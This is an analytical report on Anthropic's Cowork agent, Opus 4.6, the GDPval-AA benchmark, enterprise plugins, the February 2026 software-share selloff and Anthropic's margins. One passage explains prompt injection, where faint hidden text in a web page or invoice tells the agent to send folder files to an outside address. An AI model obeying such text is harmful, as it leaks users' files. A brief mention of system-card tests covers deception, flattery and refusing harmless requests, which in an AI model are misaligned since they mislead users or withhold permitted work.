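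According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, the company's marketing and data staff had begun using Claude Code instead of the chatbot for work such as building tools and mining data, and Anthropic noticed customers doing the same. People who put up with a terminal to do work that isn't programming must find it useful. But employees of an AI company are not typical office workers, and Anthropic did not say how many customers did this.

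Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported at Cowork's launch that it was a research preview, an early version for testing, available only to Max subscribers with Apple computers. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), access widened to Pro subscribers on 16 January, Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January, and Windows users on 10 February, two days before Anthropic announced the funding round. Some accounts wrongly put both launches in February.

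### An expenses report in Cowork

A Cowork user chooses a folder, and Claude can then read, edit and create files in it. Suppose a sales manager comes back from a trip with 40 screenshots of receipts and asks for an expenses spreadsheet. Claude writes a plan, then opens each image, notes the date, seller and amount, and sorts the entries into travel, hotels and meals. Two screenshots show the same taxi fare, so Claude counts it once and adds a note to say so. It then saves the spreadsheet in the folder. While Claude works, the manager can follow its progress, correct it, or queue a second job, such as drafting a trip report from scattered notes.

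A chatbot could have read the same receipts, but the manager would have had to upload them, copy out the answer and format it. Cowork does those steps too. It runs on the same foundations as Claude Code, and it can also use connectors, which link Claude to outside services, and a browser extension for tasks on websites.

Anthropic published two warnings with the launch. The first was that Claude can delete files if told to, and may misunderstand what the user meant. A manager who asks it to clear out old receipts could lose some that are still needed for taxes. Claude asks before any significant action, but this helps only if the user reads the question. The second warning was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A web page or a supplier's invoice might contain text too faint for a person to notice that tells the agent to send other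 files from the folder to an outside address. Anthropic had built defences against this, but wrote that agent safety was "still an active area of development in the industry". These risks are a reason for offices to keep an agent away from their paperwork, especially those with the most valuable paperwork, such as law firms and banks.

Customers also had to trust Cowork's output. Axios raised the common complaint among workers and managers that AI tools produce "workslop", error-filled work that takes more time to correct than it saves. Anthropic replied that Cowork used the architecture of Claude Code, and that engineers would not rely on Claude Code if they constantly had to clean up after it. Their reliance is weaker evidence for office work, because programmers can test code, whereas a misread digit in an expenses sheet produces no error message. Someone has to compare the sheet with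 the receipts, and checking a legal memo properly can take nearly as long as writing it.

On launch day, the technology newsletter Every called Cowork "genuinely new" but found it unpolished and less robust than Claude Code. It recommended Cowork to patient Max subscribers and advised anyone who needed a more polished product to wait a few weeks.

### What changed in Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 kept Opus 4.5's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The most useful change for office work was probably to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It grew from 200,000 tokens in Opus 4.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 1 million in a trial version for Opus 4.6. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, enough to hold a large company's contracts with its main suppliers.

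Anthropic charged more per token for prompts above 200,000 tokens, at $10 per million input tokens and $37.50 per million output tokens. A lawyer would pay 75 cents for the model to read 150,000 tokens of contracts once, and $9 for 900,000 tokens.

A large context window is useful only if the model can find information in it. Opus 4.6 scored 76% on one version of MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can retrieve information buried in up to a million tokens of text. Anthropic compared this with 18.5% for Sonnet 4.5, an older and cheaper model, presumably because Opus 4.5's window was too short for the test. The improvement is large, but a model with this score could still miss some contracts when a lawyer needs to find every one that a merger would cancel.

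The model could also write up to 128,000 tokens in one answer, twice the previous limit. When a conversation neared the limit of the context window, a feature called compaction replaced its older parts with a summary so that the agent could continue a long job. Developers could choose among four effort levels to balance quality against speed and cost. Anthropic improved Claude's Excel add-in and released a preview of one for PowerPoint, putting the model inside programs that office workers already used.

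Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, alongside the launch. In the company's own automated tests, Opus 4.6 showed deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse about as rarely as Opus 4.5 had. It also refused fewer harmless requests in Anthropic's testing than any other recent Claude model. This matters to businesses because when an agent wrongly refuses halfway through a job, someone else has to finish it.

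### GDPval-AA

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 was good at office work was the model's result on GDPval-AA, a test run by Artificial Analysis. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks, which OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. LabIndex, an unofficial index of AI tests, counts 1,320 tasks and gives the professionals' average experience as 14 years. Artificial Analysis uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, by LabIndex's count.

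In one task, the model acts as the sound technician for a touring band. It must draw a one-page stage plan for five musicians, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The model has to keep track of each musician's needs, since the drummer sings but does not use an earpiece, and the bass player also brings an accordion. In another task, the model must write a daily task list for the staff of an electronics shop.

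The model receives the instructions and any reference files, then uses a command line and a web browser to produce the documents it submits. An AI judge, which in early 2026 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compares two models' submissions for the same task without knowing which model made which. It picks the better submission or declares a tie.

Artificial Analysis turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

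chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm picks the ratings that best fit all the verdicts, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Since only differences between ratings matter, it has to fix one model's rating as a reference point, and in early 2026 it set a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 1000.

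Opus 4.6 scored 1606, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best rival at the time, scored 1462. With a 144-point lead, Opus 4.6 would be expected to win about 70% of their contests. The table's ratings come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* as of 6 March 2026, and its win rates are calculated from the formula.

| Model | Released | Rating | Margin of error | Chance that Opus 4.6 wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
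| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 1667 | −37 / +41 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 1633 | −42 / +39 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1606 | −36 / +42 | |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 1462 | −32 / +36 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1416 | −32 / +33 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 1311 | −29 / +31 | 85% |

The lead over GPT-5.2 was well outside the margin of error. Artificial Analysis ran the test with Anthropic before the launch, so Anthropic could have left a poor result out of its announcement. But Anthropic's main competitor had written the tasks, so they were unlikely to favour Claude.

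Opus 4.6 was also the most expensive model Artificial Analysis had yet run on GDPval-AA, according to the firm's *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026). It used about 160 million tokens on the 220 tasks, 30% to 60% more than Opus 4.5. That is about 727,000 tokens per task, which would cost $3.64 at the input price. Output tokens cost five times as much and reread text a tenth as much, so the real figure could be higher or lower. An office worker who costs $350 a day costs about $3.64 for five minutes, so few employers would object to the price if the documents were good enough to use.

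The rating compares models only with one another and doesn't measure whether their work is good enough for an employer. Opus 4.6 could win 70% of its contests with GPT-5.2 even if a manager would send back both documents. The original GDPval compared AI work with that of human experts, which is closer to what an employer wants to know.

The judging has weaknesses too. LabIndex puts agreement between graders on GDPval tasks at only about 66% to 71%. Random disagreement would push win rates towards 50%, so it cannot explain a 70% win rate, but a consistent preference for attractive documents could. Artificial Analysis itself noted Opus 4.6's professional-looking layouts, and contrasted its colour-coded schedule for a video shoot with GPT-5.2's plain table. Clients also like good layouts, but they notice wrong figures as well.

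Paid work is also messier than these tasks. Each task is self-contained and comes with complete instructions, whereas an analyst often spends the first day finding out what the client wants and which of four spreadsheets is current. By autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis had left GDPval-AA out of its main index. The most heavily weighted replacement was a test based on projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis also had a separate test of legal work, in which any document containing a serious fabrication received no credit, however good the rest was. A law firm would have learned more from results on those tests than from Opus 4.6's rating in February.

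Opus 4.6 led for less than a month. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, released later in February at $3 and $15 per million tokens, rated slightly higher, though within the margin of error. Anthropic also made Sonnet 4.6 the default model in Cowork on the Free and Pro plans (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*), so many Cowork users soon had no reason to use Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 overtook both models in March.

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A ten-point lead implies a win rate of about 51%. These scores can't be compared with February's because the scale has a new reference point. Opus 4.6 had dropped out of the top fifteen, and Dubach (2026) notes that Anthropic may retire it as early as 5 February 2027, a year after its launch. An investor in February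 2026 could reasonably have taken Opus 4.6's score as a sign that Anthropic was able to build the best model for office work. But keeping customers would depend on doing so again every few months, and by November Anthropic's lead had almost gone.

### What the launches could have added to the $14 billion

If Anthropic used its 28-day formula in February, Opus 4.6 was on sale for only about the last quarter of the period behind the $14 billion. The price had not changed, so the model could add revenue only if customers used more tokens. Suppose that Opus models supplied half of Anthropic's revenue, that every customer switched on the first day, and that each then used 45% more tokens, the middle of the range Artificial Analysis measured. That would have raised the total by less than 6%:

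½ × 45% × ¼ = 5.6%, or about $750 million of the $14 billion

The true contribution was almost certainly smaller. Companies test a new model before they switch, and subscribers pay the same fee however many tokens they use. Much of any increase would have come from programmers rather than new kinds of office work.

Cowork had been out for a month, but Anthropic included it in subscriptions instead of selling it separately, so it added revenue mainly when someone subscribed or moved to a more expensive plan to get it. To account for even 1% of the run rate, or $140 million a year, it would have had to bring in about 117,000 new subscribers at $100 a month, or 583,000 at $20. Limited availability made that difficult in the first month. Team and Enterprise customers had had Cowork for less than three weeks, and Windows users, who make up most of the office market, had had it for two days.

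The $14 billion therefore reflects Anthropic's business almost as it was before either launch. Cowork and Opus 4.6 mattered to the Series G price as reasons to expect more growth, but in February nobody outside the company had revenue figures to test that expectation.

If coding supplied between a third and two thirds of Anthropic's revenue, the company already earned roughly $5 billion to $9 billion a year from other work. Some of this came from chatbot subscribers, and much of the rest from companies that had built Claude into their own software. Selling an agent directly to analysts or lawyers was a newer business, and the fifth premise depended on it.

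### Revenue from office work since February

The S-1 gave investors their first official account of Cowork's performance. Anthropic wrote that its adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point", as Rijo reports. But Cowork had an easier start, because it went to a much larger group of existing subscribers, inside an app they already had. When Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Anthropic's run rate was about a tenth of what it was a year later, and users had to work in a terminal. Adoption is also a weak indicator of revenue when the product comes free with a subscription.

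Even if Cowork's revenue had grown as fast as Claude Code's, it would have been a small share of Anthropic's total. Claude Code reached a run rate of $1 billion about nine months after its preview. When Cowork was nine months old, in October 2026, Anthropic's total run rate was $81 billion. A $1 billion run rate would have been just over 1% of that, and three times as much would have been under 4%.

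Claude for Enterprise users who did not write code averaged under $75 a month. Claude Code's test tasks averaged $1.27 each with Opus 4.6. If office tasks cost about the same, the $55 left after the $20 seat fee would pay for about 43 tasks a month, or two per working day. A developer who handed over 20 tasks a day at that price would spend more than $500 a month. To earn a tenth of its October run rate from office users at $75 a month each, Anthropic would need 9 million of them, or 19 times Deloitte's entire staff.

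A low average does not prove that demand is weak, because it includes people who ask Claude one question a week, while those who delegate whole projects may spend many times more. Office workers also far outnumber programmers, so a small sum from each could add up to a large business. But by the autumn of 2026, the average office user was not yet spending as much as a programmer.

The S-1 and its first amendment do not appear to divide revenue between coding and other work. Sacra, which drew on both, reports only the split between metered use and subscriptions. In its November 2026 profile, Sacra still lists finance, law and business operations among Anthropic's opportunities for expansion, and notes that Anthropic had not separately disclosed any commercially significant revenue from scientific research, which it was also pursuing. Subscription revenue grew faster than metered revenue in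 the third quarter. Office workers taking up Cowork could explain this, but so could demand for Claude Code or the chatbot, which come with the same subscriptions.

On 16 September 2026, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with the Claude chatbot, which made them harder to separate. Users can now start with a simple question and go on to a long task in the same conversation, without first choosing a product. Pro and Max subscribers got the change first. *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also introduced trial versions of Claude Docs and Claude Slides, for writing documents and presentations with colleagues. Claude Code remained a separate product. OpenAI was planning a similar merger of ChatGPT and Codex.

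The merger should lead many more people to try an agent, since they no longer have to look for one. It could also be expensive. Nolan cites research from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as a simple chat did. Companies that pay by the token would cover the extra computing, but Anthropic would bear the cost for most subscribers on fixed fees.

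## The enterprise plugins and the fall in software shares

Without a plugin, an employee who gives Cowork a folder of contracts has to explain which terms the company accepts, where it keeps signed copies and who approves exceptions. A plugin lets the company write this down once for everyone who does the job. Anthropic's *Plugins overview* lists four components of a plugin. Skills are written instructions for a kind of work, and slash commands are shortcuts a user types to start a set task. Connectors link Claude to outside software and data, and sub-agents take on parts of a larger job.

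Anthropic released eleven plugins on 30 January 2026, thirteen days before it announced the Series G, and ten more on 24 February, twelve days after. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, the company's own staff had built and used the January plugins. Nine covered sales, finance, data, law, marketing, customer support, product management, biology research and personal productivity. Another searched a company's internal documents, and the last helped users make their own plugins. All eleven were open source, and any paying Claude user could install them in Cowork as a research preview. Each user had to save them on their own computer, but Anthropic promised that tools for sharing them across a company would follow within weeks.

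### Inside the legal plugin

The plugin that most alarmed investors is a small collection of text files. Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the guide that comes with it, lists five commands and six skills for in-house lawyers. The commands review a contract clause by clause, sort non-disclosure agreements, check existing agreements with a supplier, prepare briefings and draft standard replies.

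Suppose a manufacturer is buying software for $100,000 a month, and the supplier's draft contract limits its liability to three months of fees. If the software fails and stops production, the manufacturer can recover at most $300,000. The plugin includes a sample playbook, a file listing the terms a company wants. In the sample, the preferred limit is 12 months of fees, or $1.2 million, and anything from six to 24 months is acceptable. Claude compares the clause with those figures, flags it and suggests new wording. Under the playbook, Claude should refer a contract with no limit to a senior lawyer.

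The manufacturer has to supply the most important part, the playbook, itself. The sample playbook reflects American legal positions, so a Dutch company would have to rewrite it, and even an American one would want to set its own limits. The company must also connect the plugin to its own systems. The guide lists ready-made connections to Slack, Microsoft 365, the file stores Box and Egnyte, and Atlassian's project tools, none of which is a database of statutes and court decisions. The company still needs lawyers, because Anthropic tells users on the plugin's catalogue page, *Legal*, to have licensed attorneys review everything the plugin produces.

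Little in these files would stop a competitor from offering the same thing. Because the playbook is plain text, a company could also move it to another supplier's agent with modest changes. The plugin makes Claude more useful to a legal department from the first day of use, but gives the department only a weak reason to keep using Claude.

### The ten plugins of 24 February

The second release added plugins for more departments, and five of the ten plugins were for finance. Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026) describes what each one does.

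| Plugin | Work it supports |
|---|---|
| Human resources | Offer letters, plans for new starters, performance reviews, pay analysis |
| Design | Design critiques, interface text, accessibility checks, user research plans |
| Engineering | Progress summaries, incident response, release checklists, reviews of failures |
| Operations | Process documents, supplier evaluations, tracking of change requests |
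| Brand voice | Style rules drawn from a company's existing documents |
| Financial analysis | Market research, financial models, presentation templates |
| Investment banking | Review of deal documents, comparisons of similar companies, pitch materials |
| Equity research | Earnings-call transcripts, updated forecasts, research notes |
| Private equity | Finding and vetting deals, extracting financial data, modelling scenarios |
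| Wealth management | Portfolio analysis, tax exposure, rebalancing advice |

Tribe AI, an outside company, built the brand voice plugin. Slack, the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), S&P Global, Apollo and Common Room also contributed plugins for their own customers. New connectors linked Claude to Google's office software, Docusign, FactSet, MSCI, LegalZoom, WordPress, Similarweb, Harvey's AI software for lawyers, and the sales tools Apollo, Clay and Outreach.

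An analyst can use LSEG's plugin to value a company with live interest rates only if the analyst's employer already has a licence for LSEG's data, according to Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for finance* (2026). A bank using the plugin therefore pays LSEG for the data and Anthropic for the use of Claude. Anthropic warns in its guide to the finance plugins that other connectors may also need a separate subscription.

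For a large company, the new controls probably mattered more than the ten plugins. Administrators could now set up a private marketplace, an internal store containing only the plugins they had chosen. They could build plugins from templates or, in a limited trial, draw them from the company's private GitHub projects. They could also install plugins automatically, track use and cost by team, and decide which employees received each plugin, so a bank could limit the investment banking plugin to one department. In January, the bank would have had to ask thousands of employees to save files to their own laptops, which few security departments would allow.

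### The fall in early February

The heaviest selling came on Tuesday 3 February, two trading days after the first release. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) and *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) report these falls for the day.

| Company | Main business | Change on 3 February |
|---|---|---:|
| LegalZoom | Online legal documents and services | −19.7% |
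| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw legal database, legal software | −16% |
| RELX | LexisNexis legal database, data analytics | −14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and professional information | about −13% |
| LSEG | Financial data, stock exchange | nearly −13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | −11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | −10.5% |

Thomson Reuters shares had their worst day on record. Blue Owl, Ares and KKR, investment firms that lend heavily to software companies, also lost about 10% each. On 4 February the selling spread to Asia, where the Japanese software companies NEC, Nomura Research and Fujitsu fell between 8% and 11%. India's index of software exporters dropped 6%, its worst session in nearly six years, according to Reuters' *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026). Some European shares recovered part of their losses on 5 February, but the S&P 500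 software and services index fell another 4.6%. Singh and Ahmed, also of Reuters, put the index's loss since 28 January at about $1 trillion. *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull* (Edwards, 2026) gives twice that figure, presumably for a wider group of companies.

The timing suggests that the plugins did not cause the whole decline. By 5 February the index had fallen for seven sessions in a row, starting on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released anything. Thomson Reuters shares had also been falling already. During trading on 3 February they were down nearly 18% on the day and 33% on the year, so they had lost about 18% in 2026 before that morning. The plugins better explain which companies fell furthest on 3 February, since publishers of legal information and an online form-filling service have little else in common.

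On 23 February Anthropic moved share prices again by announcing that Claude Code could modernise programs written in an old language and run on IBM's machines. IBM's shares had their biggest one-day fall in more than 25 years. The software index reached a ten-month low the same day, after Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% by 2028.

The next day, Anthropic presented the second set of plugins with its partners. In its demonstration, a fictional company's lawyers used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, a legal agent rebuilt with Anthropic's tools. Thomson Reuters' shares rose more than 11% and FactSet's 6%, according to CNBC's *Software stocks rebound as Anthropic announces new partnerships*. *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal, 2026) reports gains of 7.1% for Intapp and 2.8% for Intuit,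 which had announced separate partnerships. It also quotes a strategist who thought software shares had fallen too far, so some of the rise might have come without Anthropic. The recovery was small, with the software index up 1.3% on the day and still down 23% for the year, according to a Reuters report carried by KELO. The index then needed a 30% gain to return to where it started the year.

### Software sold by the seat

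Most business software companies charge for each person who uses their product. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, told Reuters on 3 February that AI tools threaten this practice because they let businesses do more with fewer staff. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 salespeople to use a customer database, or $1.2 million a year. It then has AI agents research prospects and write follow-up messages, and finds that 700 salespeople are enough. The software vendor's annual revenue from this customer falls to $840,000, even though the customer has no plans to replace the database.

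Some investors went further and expected customers to drop the software altogether. Toby Ogg of J.P. Morgan said investors were reluctant to buy the shares because newer AI companies might compete with the vendors and customers might build their own programs. Legal software firms faced a more immediate risk because many of them build on Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the plugin as a warning to any vendor whose product was little more than a wrapper around someone else's model, since its customers could now go directly to the model's supplier.

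Mark Murphy, also of J.P. Morgan, called it "an illogical leap" to conclude from plugins that every company would write its own replacement for its most important software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI would use existing software tools instead of rebuilding them, as Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools* reports. Huang has an interest in calming these fears, since software companies are among the buyers of AI computing and Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic. But the February plugins support his argument, because much of what they do requires data or software that customers already rent from other companies.

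These replies make a convincing case that agents won't replace the software, but a much weaker one that vendors will keep selling as many seats. In the example above, the agents depend on the customer database, but the vendor still loses 30% of its revenue. The vendor could also charge for agents' use, but it would have to persuade customers to accept a new way of paying. Similarly, a data company could keep its licence fee but lose the income from the screens and tools that people use to work with the data. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* places the threat to Thomson Reuters more in its software for automating legal work, a major focus for growth, than in its legal archives. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) called the selling of shares in legal data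 companies irrational. That is fair for the archives, which the legal plugin does not contain. Thomson Reuters argued in Fortune (2026) that a model used for legal work needs authoritative sources and expert oversight, both of which the company sells.

Software companies had older problems as well. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, points out that their growth reached about 30% in the pandemic years, then fell and had not recovered, and that IT departments had been putting new money into AI instead. Software companies' share-based pay had also more than doubled since 2019, which dilutes other shareholders. Paul Wick, an investor quoted in the article, saw no real sign of corporations abandoning big software vendors for programs written with AI. He did think job cuts at large companies were hurting vendors that charge by the seat, which supports McMullan's argument, though such cuts can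 have causes other than AI.

A fall in a share price is poor evidence that customers have changed their behaviour. Suppose investors think a software company is worth $100 a share if agents do not harm its business and $40 if they do. With a 10% chance of harm, a share is worth $94. If investors raise their estimate of that chance to 35%, it is worth $79, a fall of 16%, the same as Thomson Reuters's on 3 February. The price can fall this much without any customer cancelling, and on 3 February hardly any company had had time to try the plugins.

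### What the plugins could mean for the $380 billion

The plugins added almost nothing to the $14 billion run rate. Like Cowork, they came with existing subscriptions, including the Enterprise plan described in Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve* (2026). By 12 February, the January set had been out for two weeks, and the ten later plugins had not yet been released.

The plugins did not set the price of Anthropic's funding round. Investors were already discussing that price more than three weeks before the first plugins were released, and it did not change when software shares fell. The plugins may have helped Anthropic sell more stock at that price. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) called them the latest example of why investors were excited about the company. But the round had already doubled in size by 4 February, one day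 after the worst of the selling, and a deal that large takes more than a day to arrange.

Even if the market was right about software, Anthropic could gain much less than the $1 trillion that software shares lost, which was more than two and a half times its valuation. If a customer cancels a $100 subscription and spends $20 on tokens for the same work, the software vendor loses five times what Anthropic gains, and the customer saves $80. Competition among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would tend to increase the customer's saving. A company that employs fewer people and pays for fewer software seats might spend none of the saving on Anthropic.

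Thomson Reuters' legal division brought in roughly half of the company's $1.46 billion of quarterly revenue, or about $2.9 billion a year. If Anthropic had captured all of that revenue, its February run rate would have been a fifth higher. But the same amount would be only 1.5% of the $200 billion of revenue that Coatue projected for 2031. The plugins therefore help justify Anthropic's valuation only if Claude succeeds in many kinds of office work at once. In February, they were evidence that Anthropic intended to pursue that wider market.

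### The plugins and the software companies after February

Anthropic appears to have published no figure for how many companies use the plugins. In the directory Claude Marketplaces, *knowledge-work-plugins* lists 582,300 installations of 198 skills from the open-source collection. That total is weak evidence of use in offices, because the directory's installation command adds the skills to Claude Code, and the most popular skill, with 13,800 installations, makes charts in the programming language Python. If the directory counts each skill separately, one person who installs the whole collection also adds 198 to the total.

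Anthropic kept investing in at least the legal version. It later sold a broader package, Claude for Legal, which added ready-made documents, a link to Microsoft Word, and connectors to legal systems such as iManage and Bloomberg Law, according to Spellbook, a competitor. OpenAI followed on 17 September with Astra for Law, a version of its GPT-6 model, and 26 plugins from legal software vendors. *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four of those vendors, among them Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which were already working with Anthropic. Such partnerships do not tie a software company or its customers to one AI supplier.

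The feared collapse in software earnings had not happened by the spring. *Wall Street Is Optimistic That Worst Of Software Wipeout Is Over*, a market report from March, found that forecasts of software companies' 2026 profits had risen even as their shares fell. Hedge funds' bets against the sector had reached a 17-year high at the end of February, but the funds were now reversing them. The report cites the event of 24 February as one reason.

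In *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact*, Killacky (2026) followed the shares of four legal information companies to 6 May and found that only LegalZoom's had kept falling after the initial drop, to 34% below their price at the start of the year. Killacky's page is a personal project, and many things besides Claude affect a share price over four months. Still, LegalZoom sells routine documents to people who would rather not pay a lawyer, and a general chatbot can produce those cheaply. Being named as a partner on 24 February evidently did not reassure LegalZoom's shareholders for long.

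Thomson Reuters was both a customer of Anthropic and a potential rival. It offered CoCounsel on Anthropic's technology while developing its own language model, Thomson, which Law Gazette reports was in testing at Imperial College London. Investors in private companies, meanwhile, kept backing legal AI. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) put the sector's combined valuations at $20 billion in October. That figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that a free plugin had made such companies pointless, but it is no better evidence of adoption than the low valuations in February were.

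### Spellbook and other customers turned competitors

Spellbook, a Canadian company founded in 2018, sells a tool that checks contracts against a customer's playbook and edits them inside Microsoft Word. Anthropic's legal plugin offered much the same service to in-house legal teams, which provided about 60% of Spellbook's revenue. Spellbook's chief executive, Scott Stevenson, told Asplund in *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts* that the publicity had helped his company. Spellbook was giving about 200 demonstrations a week in December and 450 after the headlines about Claude. Stevenson called the general tools "gateway drugs for lawyers", who try them and then want something more specialised. The figures count demonstrations rather than sales, and a chief executive is unlikely to tell an interviewer that he is losing to a much larger competitor, but the increase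 is large.

Sacra, relying on Forbes, later reported that Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. However, an undated Anthropic case study shows Spellbook still using Claude in 2026. Spellbook had moved its contract reviews from Sonnet 4.6 to the more expensive Opus 4.6 after customers complained of having to run a review three or four times to find everything. Both accounts could be true if Spellbook shifted its spending after the case study, or kept Claude for the hardest work and sent most of its work elsewhere. Its marketing in April advertised a choice of Claude, GPT-5 and other models, so it could already switch well before the Forbes report.

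The case study also describes a method that makes it easier to switch models. Spellbook uses Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to set a standard for what a good review should find, and its own experts check the result. It then looks for other models that come close to that standard. One of its tests runs the same review ten times and scores how consistently the model finds the same problems. A company with a test like that can tell within days whether a cheaper model is good enough. Anthropic might then earn far less from setting the standard than a competitor earns from doing thousands of reviews.

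Other customers had similar reasons to be wary. *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Anthropic's launch of Claude Design blindsided Figma, a design software company that had been its partner. In the summer Anthropic also announced plans to develop drugs while selling its models to pharmaceutical companies. Palantir's Alex Karp and the investors David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya used this to warn Anthropic's customers against trusting it with their data, though all three have interests in its competitors. An Anthropic executive quoted in Semafor responded that Claude Code had not killed the coding tools Replit and Cursor. That is true, but Cursor responded to the competition by building its own models, which should worry Anthropic as a supplier.

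Anthropic would directly lose little revenue if legal software firms left. Harvey, one of the largest, had annual recurring revenue of $190 million by Asplund's figures. If it spent a quarter of that on Anthropic's models, it would have accounted for about 0.3% of Anthropic's February run rate. Losing customers across many fields would matter more, and price may be a more common reason for them to leave than competition from Anthropic. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed reports that customers were turning to cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model.

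## Computing costs and the path from revenue to profit

Anthropic's revenue was growing fast in February 2026, but so were its costs, and investors priced the Series G on the assumption that the revenue would eventually become profit.

Anthropic has four main kinds of cost. Running Claude for customers takes computing power, and that bill grows with every token sold. Training a new model also takes computing power, but its cost doesn't depend on how many customers use the model, and Anthropic pays it before the model earns anything. The company also pays its staff, partly in shares, and had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Finally, Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep a fee on each sale through their marketplaces.

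Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, and gross margin is gross profit as a percentage of revenue. Operating profit also subtracts research, selling and administrative costs. Adjusted operating profit adds back expenses the company chooses to exclude, which for Anthropic are stock-based pay and non-cash donations. The filings give the operating result, the adjusted margin and the cost of revenue, from which gross margin can be calculated.

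| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.4 |
| **Gross profit** | **13.9** |
| Research and development | −9.7 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | −4.9 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Pay in shares and non-cash donations, added back | +2.3 |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **1.6** |

Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure for research. It is probably the whole research budget, including salaries, because *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) estimates Anthropic's total computing costs at only about $9 billion, or 55% of revenue.

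The gross margin works out to 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Before the filing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* estimated Anthropic's margins at 44% and argued that they had to reach 70%. But the 85% figure probably excludes marketplace fees, which would be roughly $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion at 6% to 10% of revenue. Including them would lower the gross margin to between 75% and 79%.

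The gross margin also excludes the cost of training models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Anthropic has to keep replacing its models to keep its customers, so training is a recurring cost rather than a one-off investment. If all research counts as a cost of staying in business, the 85% margin falls to 26%, before subtracting spending on sales and administration.

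### What investors could know in February 2026

Investors without access to Anthropic's books had a few press reports about its costs. The Information reported in January that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40% for 2025, ten percentage points lower than it had hoped, because running Claude on Google's and Amazon's machines had cost more than planned. The Wall Street Journal had reported in November that the company expected to break even in 2028. Coatue's slides forecast a $14 billion loss for 2026.

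EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarises remarks Dario Amodei made at a conference in December 2025 about how Anthropic decided how much computing capacity to order. Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows what revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations.

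The accounts later showed heavy computing costs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. The ratio in Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the figure at nearly $1.50 for the last quarter of the year. An investor who saw those figures in February would have had to believe that revenue would soon exceed computing costs by a wide margin.

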